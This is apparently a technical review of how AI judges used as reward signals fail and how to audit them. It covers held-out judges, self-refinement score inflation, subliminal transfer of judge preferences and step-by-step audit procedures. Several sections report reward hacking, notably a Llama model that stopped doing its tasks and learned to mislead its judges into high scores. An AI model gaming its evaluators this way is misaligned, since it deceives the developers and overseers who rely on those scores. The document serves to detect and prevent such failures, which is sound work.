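In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) controlled length by multiplying each reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to the average for its group. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way on a reward model's scores, its answers grew moderately longer at first and then became shorter, while the reward rose about as much as under ordinary GRPO. Subtracting a length penalty instead worked badly at every strength they tried, because the model could raise its total reward by writing less.

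Shorter outputs can also be worse. On MATH500, ordinary GRPO scored 87.2% with an average of 5,788 tokens. One method that penalised length cut the average to 1,265 tokens, but accuracy fell to 60.5%. Li and colleagues' own method scored 88.7% with 2,405 tokens. These runs used checkable answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain the fall in accuracy.

Outputs can shrink sharply even without a length penalty. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a model trained with GRPO to predict the correct label began to guess instead of reasoning, and its outputs became much shorter after about 70 steps. An auditor should investigate a sharp fall in length as carefully as a sharp rise.

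## Checking whether higher scores mean better answers

If a judge's scores rise during training, the answers may have improved, or the model may have learned to exploit the judge's errors. The usual check is to have a held-out judge, one not used in training, grade the model's answers from before and after training. Many papers do this by reporting results on judge-graded benchmarks. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, for example, supports its training method with scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

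### What a held-out judge can detect

A rise in a judge's score has three possible sources: better answers (q), errors that both judges make (s), and errors that only one of them makes (u). For the training judge and the held-out judge, the changes are

$$\Delta_{\text{train}} = \Delta q + \Delta s + \Delta u_{\text{train}} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{held-out}} = \Delta q + \Delta s + \Delta u_{\text{held-out}}$$

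Training rewards the model for exploiting errors specific to the training judge, but not errors specific to the held-out judge, so the last term should stay near zero. Suppose the training judge's average score rises by 2.0 points and the held-out judge's by 0.8. If both judges use the scale in the same way, about 1.2 points come from errors that only the training judge makes. The other 0.8 could come from real improvement, errors that both judges share, or both. Quality could even have fallen by 0.5 points while shared errors added 1.3.

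A flat or falling score from the held-out judge is therefore good evidence that training went wrong, but a rising score doesn't prove that it went well. The check is most useful when the held-out judge and the training judge share few errors. A judge related to the training judge is a poor choice, for the same reasons that preference leakage occurs.

### Early evidence from self-refinement

Two studies from 2024 found that a judge's scores can rise without the answers improving, even when no model is being trained. In self-refinement, a model revises its own text over several rounds, guided by its own grades.

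In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. Each model revised and scored its own versions using the same rubric. Three people also graded each version by that rubric, without seeing the earlier versions. GPT-3.5's scores for its own essays rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and the human scores for its later versions went up.

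The gap between the judge's scores and people's appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it widened when that number rose from one to three. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the current essay gave scores close to people's. A held-out judge should therefore see the prompt and the answer but not the exchange that produced it.

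Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested six models on translation, maths and writing sentences with required words. They defined bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the output's true score. Over ten rounds of revising translations, GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own work higher and higher scores, while an automatic comparison with reference translations showed no improvement. One graduate student graded 50 translations per model from before and after the revisions and found no measurable gain either. Measured against the student's marks, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 on a 25-point scale, and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6.

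Part of that rise comes from the procedure. The models kept a revision only if they scored it higher than the previous version, so the recorded score could never fall. Even a judge that scored at random would have produced rising scores. The same problem arises when a developer fine-tunes a model on the highest-scoring of several answers.

### A held-out judge that missed the failure

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tracked both scores during training. It used scores from a reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, as a proxy for true quality. The reference judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to match these scores. Judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output a score directly. Judges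 with reasoning had up to 8 billion parameters and first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the reference judge's.

The two kinds of judge agreed with the reference judge almost equally well on 738 test examples. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.3, and the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8. Based on this test, a developer would have had little reason to choose one over the other.

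Liu and colleagues then used rewards from the fitted judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the training judge and the reference judge both scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

When the training judge didn't reason, its scores for most models reached the maximum of 9, but the reference judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented it. Liu and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty with the Llama model and the largest judge, but the reference score still fell at all four values of β they tested, from 0.001 to 0.1. In these runs, the held-out check exposed the failure, as intended.

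With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores rose to high levels, so training had succeeded by the standard check. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had stopped doing the tasks and had learned to mislead the judge into giving high scores. It did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. The reference scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, as one would expect if the models had discovered an effective trick.

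The judge's prompt already included an instruction to look for answers written to manipulate the score and to treat them as very poor. Liu and colleagues made several more changes to the prompt to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect it.

GPT-4.1 also overrated the Llama model's answers on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where it compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama model won 89.6% of these comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and slightly less than OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). This benchmark uses pairwise judging and different prompts, so the trick did not depend on the training conditions. Controlling for style raised the win rate from 85.6% to 89.6%, so it didn't reveal the problem.

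The model did worse on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software engineering and maths, with a win rate of 39.1% against a stronger baseline. The two Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard.

The two judges that missed the trick were not fully independent. The reasoning judge was trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and may have acquired its weaknesses. GPT-4.1 wasn't used in the experiment's training, but it comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues didn't report Arena-Hard scores for these answers from another developer's judge.

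### Changing the judge

Liu and colleagues then changed how they built the training judge. The table shows each training judge's agreement with the reference judge, alongside the results of training a model on that judge's rewards.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference scores of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell while training scores rose |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell while training scores rose |
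| 8B, reasoning learned from scores only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell while training scores rose |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Worse than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short, worse than with long |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |

When given the rubric that the reference judge wrote for each prompt, the judge without reasoning had the highest agreement with the reference judge in the table, but the models it trained still failed. The 4B judge with long reasoning and the 8B judge that learned from scores alone agreed with the reference judge equally well, but training models with them produced opposite results. The agreement test used answers that other models wrote before training began, so it couldn't show how a judge would respond to answers that a model had optimised against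 it.

The judges with short, medium and long reasoning wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring. Liu and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning by these judges is crucial for training models that score well with the reference judge. But the reference judge also gave high scores to answers that didn't do the task, so the higher scores don't show that longer reasoning led to better answers.

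Pairwise judging, in which each answer's reward was the share of other answers in its group that it beat, didn't solve the problem. A fitted 8B judge chose the same winner as the reference judge 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Training with the non-reasoning judge led to falling scores from the reference judge. After training with the reasoning judge, the Llama model produced another set of misleading answers, which won 90.8% of the creative-writing comparisons and 86.2% of those on hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8% on hard prompts. Pairwise training also took about six times as long.

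The only human check on the answers in this study was the researchers' own inspection, so the reference scores alone can't show whether the models improved before they learned to mislead the judges.

### Checking against known answers

Questions with known answers allow a check that doesn't depend on another judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B solve GSM8K maths problems and judge its own solutions without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer solutions it had accepted over ones it had rejected. A program checked the final answers, but neither the judge nor the training used its results. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

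Accuracy was this low because Zhou used an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning. The format matters because a judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers. If a is the model's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and M the share of correct answers it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - a = (1-a)F - aM$$

A judge that accepts many wrong answers overstates accuracy most on tasks that the model usually fails. If it accepts 90% of wrong answers (F = 0.9) and rejects 5% of right ones (M = 0.05), it overstates accuracy by 71 percentage points when the model gets 20% of answers right, but by only 4.5 points when the model gets 90% right. When Zhou let the models reason normally and they solved 76% to 88% of the problems, the gap between judged and actual accuracy was 9 to 13 points.

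Zhou then gave the wrong answers to other judges. The table shows the percentage of these answers that each judge accepted before and after the model trained on its own verdicts.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

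The larger Qwen judge, Gemma and Llama were not used in training, but all three accepted more wrong answers afterwards. Llama's increase was the smallest. Rewarding answers based on the unanimous verdict of the three-family panel made the problem worse. The panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3-14B, which was still not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

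The failure doesn't occur in every run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both the trained model and the judge, in three of five runs the acceptance rate rose without any gain in accuracy. One run without the failure therefore doesn't show that a training method is safe.

The judges were much harder to mislead when they had to write down their own answer before comparing it with the model's. Qwen3-4B accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers this way, but still accepted 71.9% when it was instead told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain. The judge has to be able to solve the problem, though. On programming tasks, writing its own solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, so it doesn't yet work for letters or essays.

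Checking a model's responses against known answers can reveal damage that doesn't show in its overall accuracy. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know. After training with a strict judge, Llama-3.1-8B stopped answering 98% of the questions about capitals of former states that it had previously answered correctly. The training set had 750 questions, and the judge had rejected 11 of the model's 12 correct answers about these capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented the model from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it hadn't forgotten most of them.

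The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate looked much the same as they did after training with an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random. An auditor would find the loss only by sorting the questions by topic. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. The two models Yue and Vance trained with this vote stopped giving 85% and 95% of the known capitals in this group.

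### Using a panel for open-ended tasks

Most tasks that need a judge have no known answer, so the auditor has to rely partly on other judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI, compared a training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. At regular checkpoints, they looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and calculated

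$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new passes that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new passes}}$$

This measure excludes what the model could already do and reflects what it is currently learning from training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward. Results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, are consistent with this difference. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving.

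Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the criteria in the trained model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the criteria. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the difference stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores stopped rising. This could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it doesn't test whether the criteria are right.

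The rubric caused a separate problem, even when the model was trained with the stronger judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A held-out judge that uses the training rubric will miss anything the rubric leaves out, so the auditor should also ask for an overall judgment without the rubric.

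A judge could pass tests for position, length, self-preference and family favouritism and still credit answers for requirements they don't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36% of cases, the judge passed an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match in topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same for both.

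Agreement among a panel's judges is only limited evidence that their verdict is right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take improper shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs. People also labelled some of the hardest cases. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of these, but their verdict matched the human label on only 18 of those 23. They were probably more accurate on ordinary runs, since the labelled cases were chosen to be difficult.

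Judges can be accurate when the question is narrow. *EvilGenie* (2025) used them to detect programs that cheated on coding tests. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case of cheating. *EvilGenie* warns that larger programs and more complex goals are probably harder to check. An auditor can ask a held-out judge whether an answer is trying to manipulate its score, but Liu and colleagues' results show that a negative reply isn't enough to rule out manipulation.

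### Running an adequate check

An adequate check combines people reading the answers, scores from unrelated judges, and results on tasks with known answers. The same check applies when a developer retrains a model after correcting a judge's bias.

1. Before training, set aside prompts, judges and human graders for the final check. Don't use them to tune the training judge or to choose which version of the model to keep.
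2. Read a random sample of the new model's answers, along with the ones that scored highest. Read more from any point in training where the score suddenly rose.
3. Have people compare old and new answers without knowing which model wrote them. Choose people who can check the content, and give them time and sources to do so.
4. Have judges from several unrelated families compare the same answers, once with the training rubric and once without it.
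5. Add questions with known answers, and have the training judge and the held-out judges grade the model's responses without seeing the key. Track accuracy for each type of question and the share of wrong answers that each judge accepts.

A judge tuned on a few examples can look better than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune its prompt, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

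A reader can catch a widespread problem in a small sample of answers. If 5% of answers contain a trick, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, although the reader still has to recognise the trick. In Liu and colleagues' study, the trick was so common that reading a handful of answers would have been enough.

If the judges prefer the new answers but people don't, the developer shouldn't treat the higher scores as an improvement. Human approval isn't conclusive either. Zhou cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead human evaluators. Checking a model's answers against known correct ones guards against this, but only for tasks that have them. High accuracy in maths, for example, doesn't show that a model now writes more tactful letters of condolence.

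## Testing whether a judge passes on unrelated preferences

A judge can have a disposition unrelated to the answers it grades. Suppose a developer's prompt tells a judge to be blunt, and the judge grades lists of numbers. If a model trained on its grades becomes blunter, the graded answers will not show why.

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which a model was told to love owls and then continued lists of numbers. A copy of the model trained on those lists began to name owls as its favourite animal.

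In that experiment, the copy imitated the other model's text, as the students did in the preference leakage experiment. A judge gives the trained model no text to imitate, so a trait could reach that model only through the judge's labels or scores.

### Labels from a judge that loves cats

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, a study from ETH Zurich, used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy, with no special instructions, wrote five number lists for each prompt. The other was the judge, and its prompt said that it loved cats, lions or pandas. It gave no verdict in words. Instead, the researchers scored each list by how much the animal prompt raised its probability for the judge:

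$$\Delta s = \log p(\text{list} \mid \text{animal prompt}) - \log p(\text{list} \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

For each prompt, Magistrali and colleagues used the list with the highest Δs as the chosen answer and the list with the lowest as the rejected answer. They then trained the neutral copy by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen lists, by DPO on the pairs, or by both in sequence. In a swapped condition, they reversed the labels. For a control, they picked lists using the neutral prompt alone. They tested each model with 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favourite animal. The table shows how far the preference for the judge's animal ended above or below the control, on the study's scale.

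| Animal | Training | Original labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Fine-tuning | +0.90 | −0.32 |
| Cat | DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Cat | Fine-tuning, then DPO | +2.13 | −4.44 |
| Lion | Fine-tuning | +1.98 | −0.28 |
| Lion | DPO | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Lion | Fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.01 | −4.12 |
| Panda | Fine-tuning | +1.04 | −0.31 |
| Panda | DPO | +0.29 | −1.07 |
| Panda | Fine-tuning, then DPO | +4.47 | −0.01 |

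Every shift was in the expected direction. The swapped condition is the better comparison for DPO because both models trained on the same pairs and only the labels differed. The gap between the two models was about 13 points for cats and lions. For pandas it was 1.4 points, and the model with the original labels preferred pandas more than the swapped model did on only 52% of the questions, which is close to chance.

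The reported margins of error reflect only the 50 questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training. Magistrali and colleagues also struggled to show that each judge moved its own animal more than the others. The result was clearest when the judge saw the instruction "Produce numbers" in place of the original prompt.

In a second round, the trained models wrote new lists, which were labelled by the same procedure. With fine-tuning, which had passed on less of the preference in the first round, the gap between original and swapped labels grew from 1.22 to 1.92 for cats, from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions and from 1.35 to 1.92 for pandas. With DPO, the gap shrank from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats, from 13.24 to 9.58 for lions and from 1.36 to 0.18 for pandas.

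Most developers use a judge's verdicts, not the probabilities it gives to whole answers. Magistrali and colleagues tested something closer to a verdict. They asked the judge which of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences", in both orders, and averaged the probabilities of its two possible replies. If the judge's preference had passed on, the model trained with DPO on the original labels should have preferred the judge's animal more than the model trained on swapped labels did. This happened on none of the cat questions, 12% of the lion questions and 34% of the panda questions, so all three results went in the opposite direction. When the judge had itself been trained to love the animal, the figures were 2% for cats, 84% for lions and 62% for pandas. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the results don't show that ordinary verdicts reliably pass on a preference.

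A stronger KL penalty may not reduce the transfer of unrelated preferences. Feng and colleagues selected pairs from existing preference data using a score like Δs, computed with OLMo-2-1B told to love owls. They then trained a copy of the model on those pairs by DPO. On one data set, the copy barely acquired the preference at β = 0.02, and raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it. In the calculation for a length bonus, by contrast, a larger β reduces the shift. Feng and colleagues suggest that the penalty favours simple changes to the model, and that a general liking for owls is a simple change that fits the data. They chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer at each setting, so a developer who changes only β may see a different pattern.

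### Paired runs under GRPO

Subtracting the neutral score isolates the effect of the animal prompt, but a developer normally trains on the judge's whole score. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether the judge's preference still passes to the trained model in that case. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 80 steps, in groups of eight answers and with a KL penalty. The models wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and rules blocked the animals' names. The judge was a copy of the model in training, and a prompt or fine-tuning made it favor one animal. Its reward for a list was the log of the probability it gave that list.

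GRPO also changes a model's preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. Kim and Choi therefore trained models in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts but with judges that loved different animals. For a pair with a sloth judge and a lemur judge, B is the log-probability that the model says "sloth" minus the log-probability that it says "lemur", averaged over 40 test items. Transfer is half the difference between the changes in B:

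$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\big)$$

In one condition, B fell by an average of 0.59 with the sloth judge and by 0.77 with the lemur judge. Comparing the two gives S = +0.09, a shift toward sloths. Without the lemur judge, the fall in B would look like evidence that a judge that loves sloths turns a model against them.

The two models, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals made 48 conditions. Kim and Choi excluded two of them before training because the model wrote too few valid lists. Of the other 46, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one in 20 such findings should be false. All 17 shifts were toward the judge's animal, and six came from lists of numbers, which can't contain letters from an animal's name. Under a stricter correction that allows for any dependence between the tests, 10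 conditions still showed transfer, but at a looser 10% rate.

In one of the 17 conditions, which used a judge with a preference for slugs, the rules failed to block related words such as "gooey" and "slithery", and these appeared in up to 18% of the early word lists. The other results held when this condition was excluded.

The effects were small. A typical S of 0.035 means the ratio of the two names' probabilities differed between the paired models by a factor of about 1.07. If one model gave both names the same probability, the other would favour the judge's animal by 51.7% to 48.3%. Kim and Choi also sampled actual answers in 12 conditions. In two of them, the choice of animal moved toward the judge's animal, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, but neither change was significant after correction for the number of tests.

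To confirm that the judges' different preferences caused the transfer, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list in two of the conditions. They split the reward into the average of the two scores and the part that differed. When they removed only the differing part, so that both runs received the same reward, S fell from +0.073 to −0.034 in one condition and from +0.089 to +0.004 in the other, though the models still moved about as far from their starting points. The drop shows that the paired comparison doesn't produce transfer by itself. Doubling the differing part didn't significantly increase transfer in either condition.

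Replacing the eight scores in each group with their ranks made no detectable difference, so the order of the answers is enough to pass on a preference. But these ranks came from finely graded probabilities. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 would probably give many number lists the same score, and a tie between two answers doesn't show which one the judge prefers.

### How a score for numbers changes a preference for animals

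The same weights produce a model's number lists and its statements about animals, so a change that makes some lists more probable can also change which animal it names. For each list i, let k_i be how much the list's log-probability rises when the weights move slightly in the direction that increases B. Let d_i be half the difference between the advantages that the two judges give it. For a small first step with learning rate η, the expected transfer is roughly

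$$S_1 \approx \eta \sum_i d_i\,k_i$$

Advantages average zero within a group, so this sum equals the number of lists times the covariance of d and k. An invented group of four lists illustrates this.

| List | d: sloth judge's extra preference | k: link with preferring sloths | d × k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +2 | +0.6 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −1 | +0.3 |

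The sum is +0.8, so the sloth judge moves this model toward sloths. The same judge would move a model toward lemurs if every k had the opposite sign. Almost everything the two judges have in common cancels out in d, so a preference that accounts for only a few per cent of the judges' effect can still have a measurable influence.

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and transfer can fail at any of them. The first is emission, in which the judge's preference affects its scores. They measured it by checking whether judges that preferred different animals disagreed more than judges that preferred the same animal but had a different prompt wording or training seed. This was true in 45 of 46 conditions. When scoring invented words, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. When scoring numbers, naming an animal in the prompt made the judge favour larger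 or smaller numbers.

Much of this transfer came from the mention of the animal, not from the judge's attitude to it. Kim and Choi retrained models in six conditions, telling the judges "You hate" the animal instead of "You love" it, and three conditions still showed transfer toward the named animal. Two did when the prompt said only that the judge had read about the animal. A developer who mentions a topic in a judge's prompt for some other reason might therefore cause a similar effect.

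The second stage is absorption, in which the lists that the judge favours are also the ones linked with the preference in the trained model. The correlation between d and k measures absorption. Averaged over several versions of each judge, absorption correlated with transfer at 0.49 across 35 conditions, which is too weak to set a pass mark. A classifier based on absorption was right about whether a condition would show clear transfer 57% of the time, while always predicting no clear transfer would have been right 61% of the time.

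In the third stage, transfer, these small pushes add up during training. As the model changes, it writes different lists, and the link between d and k can weaken or reverse. In one condition, the link reversed in all four runs that Kim and Choi recorded, although the model still shifted toward the judge's animal.

In the last stage, behaviour, the shift changes what the model says. Whether it does depends partly on the exact form of the animal's name. In one condition, the model's preference for the judge's animal rose when the name was singular and capitalised, as in a one-word reply, but fell when it was plural. Another condition had about three times as much transfer but didn't affect the capitalised singular form, and the model's answers didn't change.

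### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi ran the same test with judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, paired with judges told to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The trained models again wrote only numbers or invented words. The experiment had 12 conditions with 40 pairs of runs each, and the test items were about the model's own manner.

The judges' dispositions affected their scores in all 12 conditions. Six conditions showed significant transfer at the end of training, but in two of them the model had moved away from the judge's disposition. The clearest result came from Qwen with invented words and a harsh judge, where the average S was 0.95 times its standard deviation across pairs. This ratio measures how consistent the shift was, not its size. When Kim and Choi used the model's probabilities to calculate which answer it would choose, the choice moved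 toward the judge's disposition in three conditions, by at most one percentage point. In one of those three, the main measure had moved the other way, toward politeness.

These results are evidence that a judge's manner can influence a model through unrelated scores, but they don't show that the model becomes noticeably rude. Absorption measured before training predicted transfer better here than in the animal tests. The three conditions with the lowest absorption showed no transfer at any point, and the other nine started in the direction that absorption indicated.

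### Judges built on a different model

Kim and Choi then had Qwen judge Llama's lists and Llama judge Qwen's. None of the 46 conditions showed clear transfer, and neither did any of 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, half of which came from the trained model's own family. These judges' scores still showed the preference, but on different lists. When judging the same lists, the score differences between a pair of these judges correlated at most 0.12 with those between the trained model's own copies.

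Each comparison with the other family used only eight pairs of runs, while every condition with clear transfer in the main experiment had at least 16, so some weak effects could have gone unnoticed. The results pooled across all 46 conditions are more informative. Average transfer was 0.016 when the judge was a copy and 0.002 when it came from the other family, and the latter was not distinguishable from zero.

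Research on models that imitate text suggests that a shared base model strengthens transfer but isn't necessary for it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that transfer failed between small networks with different starting weights, but that this didn't hold at larger scale. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer in every combination it tested, including models that differed in starting weights, training data or size. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation, reporting that adding a trait's direction to a model's activations reliably makes that model's own trait-influenced text easier for it to predict, but helps less reliably with another model's text.

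Researchers also disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Feng and colleagues replicated this with 25,800 examples. A model with all its weights trained named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the smallest LoRA. But with 500,000 examples, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly, so it does not always prevent subliminal learning.

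Models larger than those in the two judge studies can also learn this way from text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B became better at counting letters after training on general answers from a copy that had practised letter counting. Neither judge study tested a trained model of more than 7 billion parameters, so the effect of a judge's scores on larger models is unknown.

Some developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, use a copy of the trained model as its judge. The risk then comes from whatever makes the judge differ from the model in training, which could be a persona in the judge's prompt or extra training for its role. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping personas and irrelevant topics out of the prompt. On current evidence, using a judge from another model family is the stronger precaution, but that judge still needs testing for the other biases.

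### Running a paired test

An auditor can adapt Kim and Choi's design to a developer's own judge and training method:

1. Choose a disposition and its opposite, such as harsh and gentle. Write two judge prompts that differ only in that word.
2. Choose tasks whose answers can't express either disposition, and discard answers that contain related words. Read a sample for indirect hints such as "gooey".
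3. Train models in pairs from the same starting weights, with the same prompts and random seeds. Use the developer's usual scoring format, and change only the judge.
4. Before and after training, measure the log-probability of describing itself as harsh minus that of describing itself as gentle, over several dozen questions. Calculate S for each pair, and also sample ordinary answers.
5. Average S over the pairs, then recalculate the average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs. The share of these averages at least as far from zero as the real one is the p-value.
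6. If there is transfer, repeat the test with a judge from another family.

If all eight pairs move the same way, the p-value is 2/256, or 0.8%. One pair is weak evidence, because S varied between pairs in the same condition with a standard deviation of about 0.034. By Kim and Choi's formula, a test with n pairs has an 80% chance of detecting an average S of 2.8/√n standard deviations. At that rate, detecting an average S of about 0.034 takes eight pairs, and detecting one half that size takes about 32. Eight pairs require 16 training runs, so most auditors will have to use a small model or short runs.

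The test questions should use the same system prompt as training. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments with imitated text, a model answered "wolves" 50.4% of the time with the training prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Testing under only one prompt could miss a preference that appears under another.

The auditor can run a check that takes less compute before any training. The harsh and gentle judges score the same answers, using several wordings of each prompt. If harsh and gentle judges disagree no more than two harsh judges do, the scores show no sign of the disposition yet. This doesn't rule out transfer, because in one of Kim and Choi's 17 conditions the preference became detectable in the scores only during training. Both checks cover only the dispositions the auditor thought to name.
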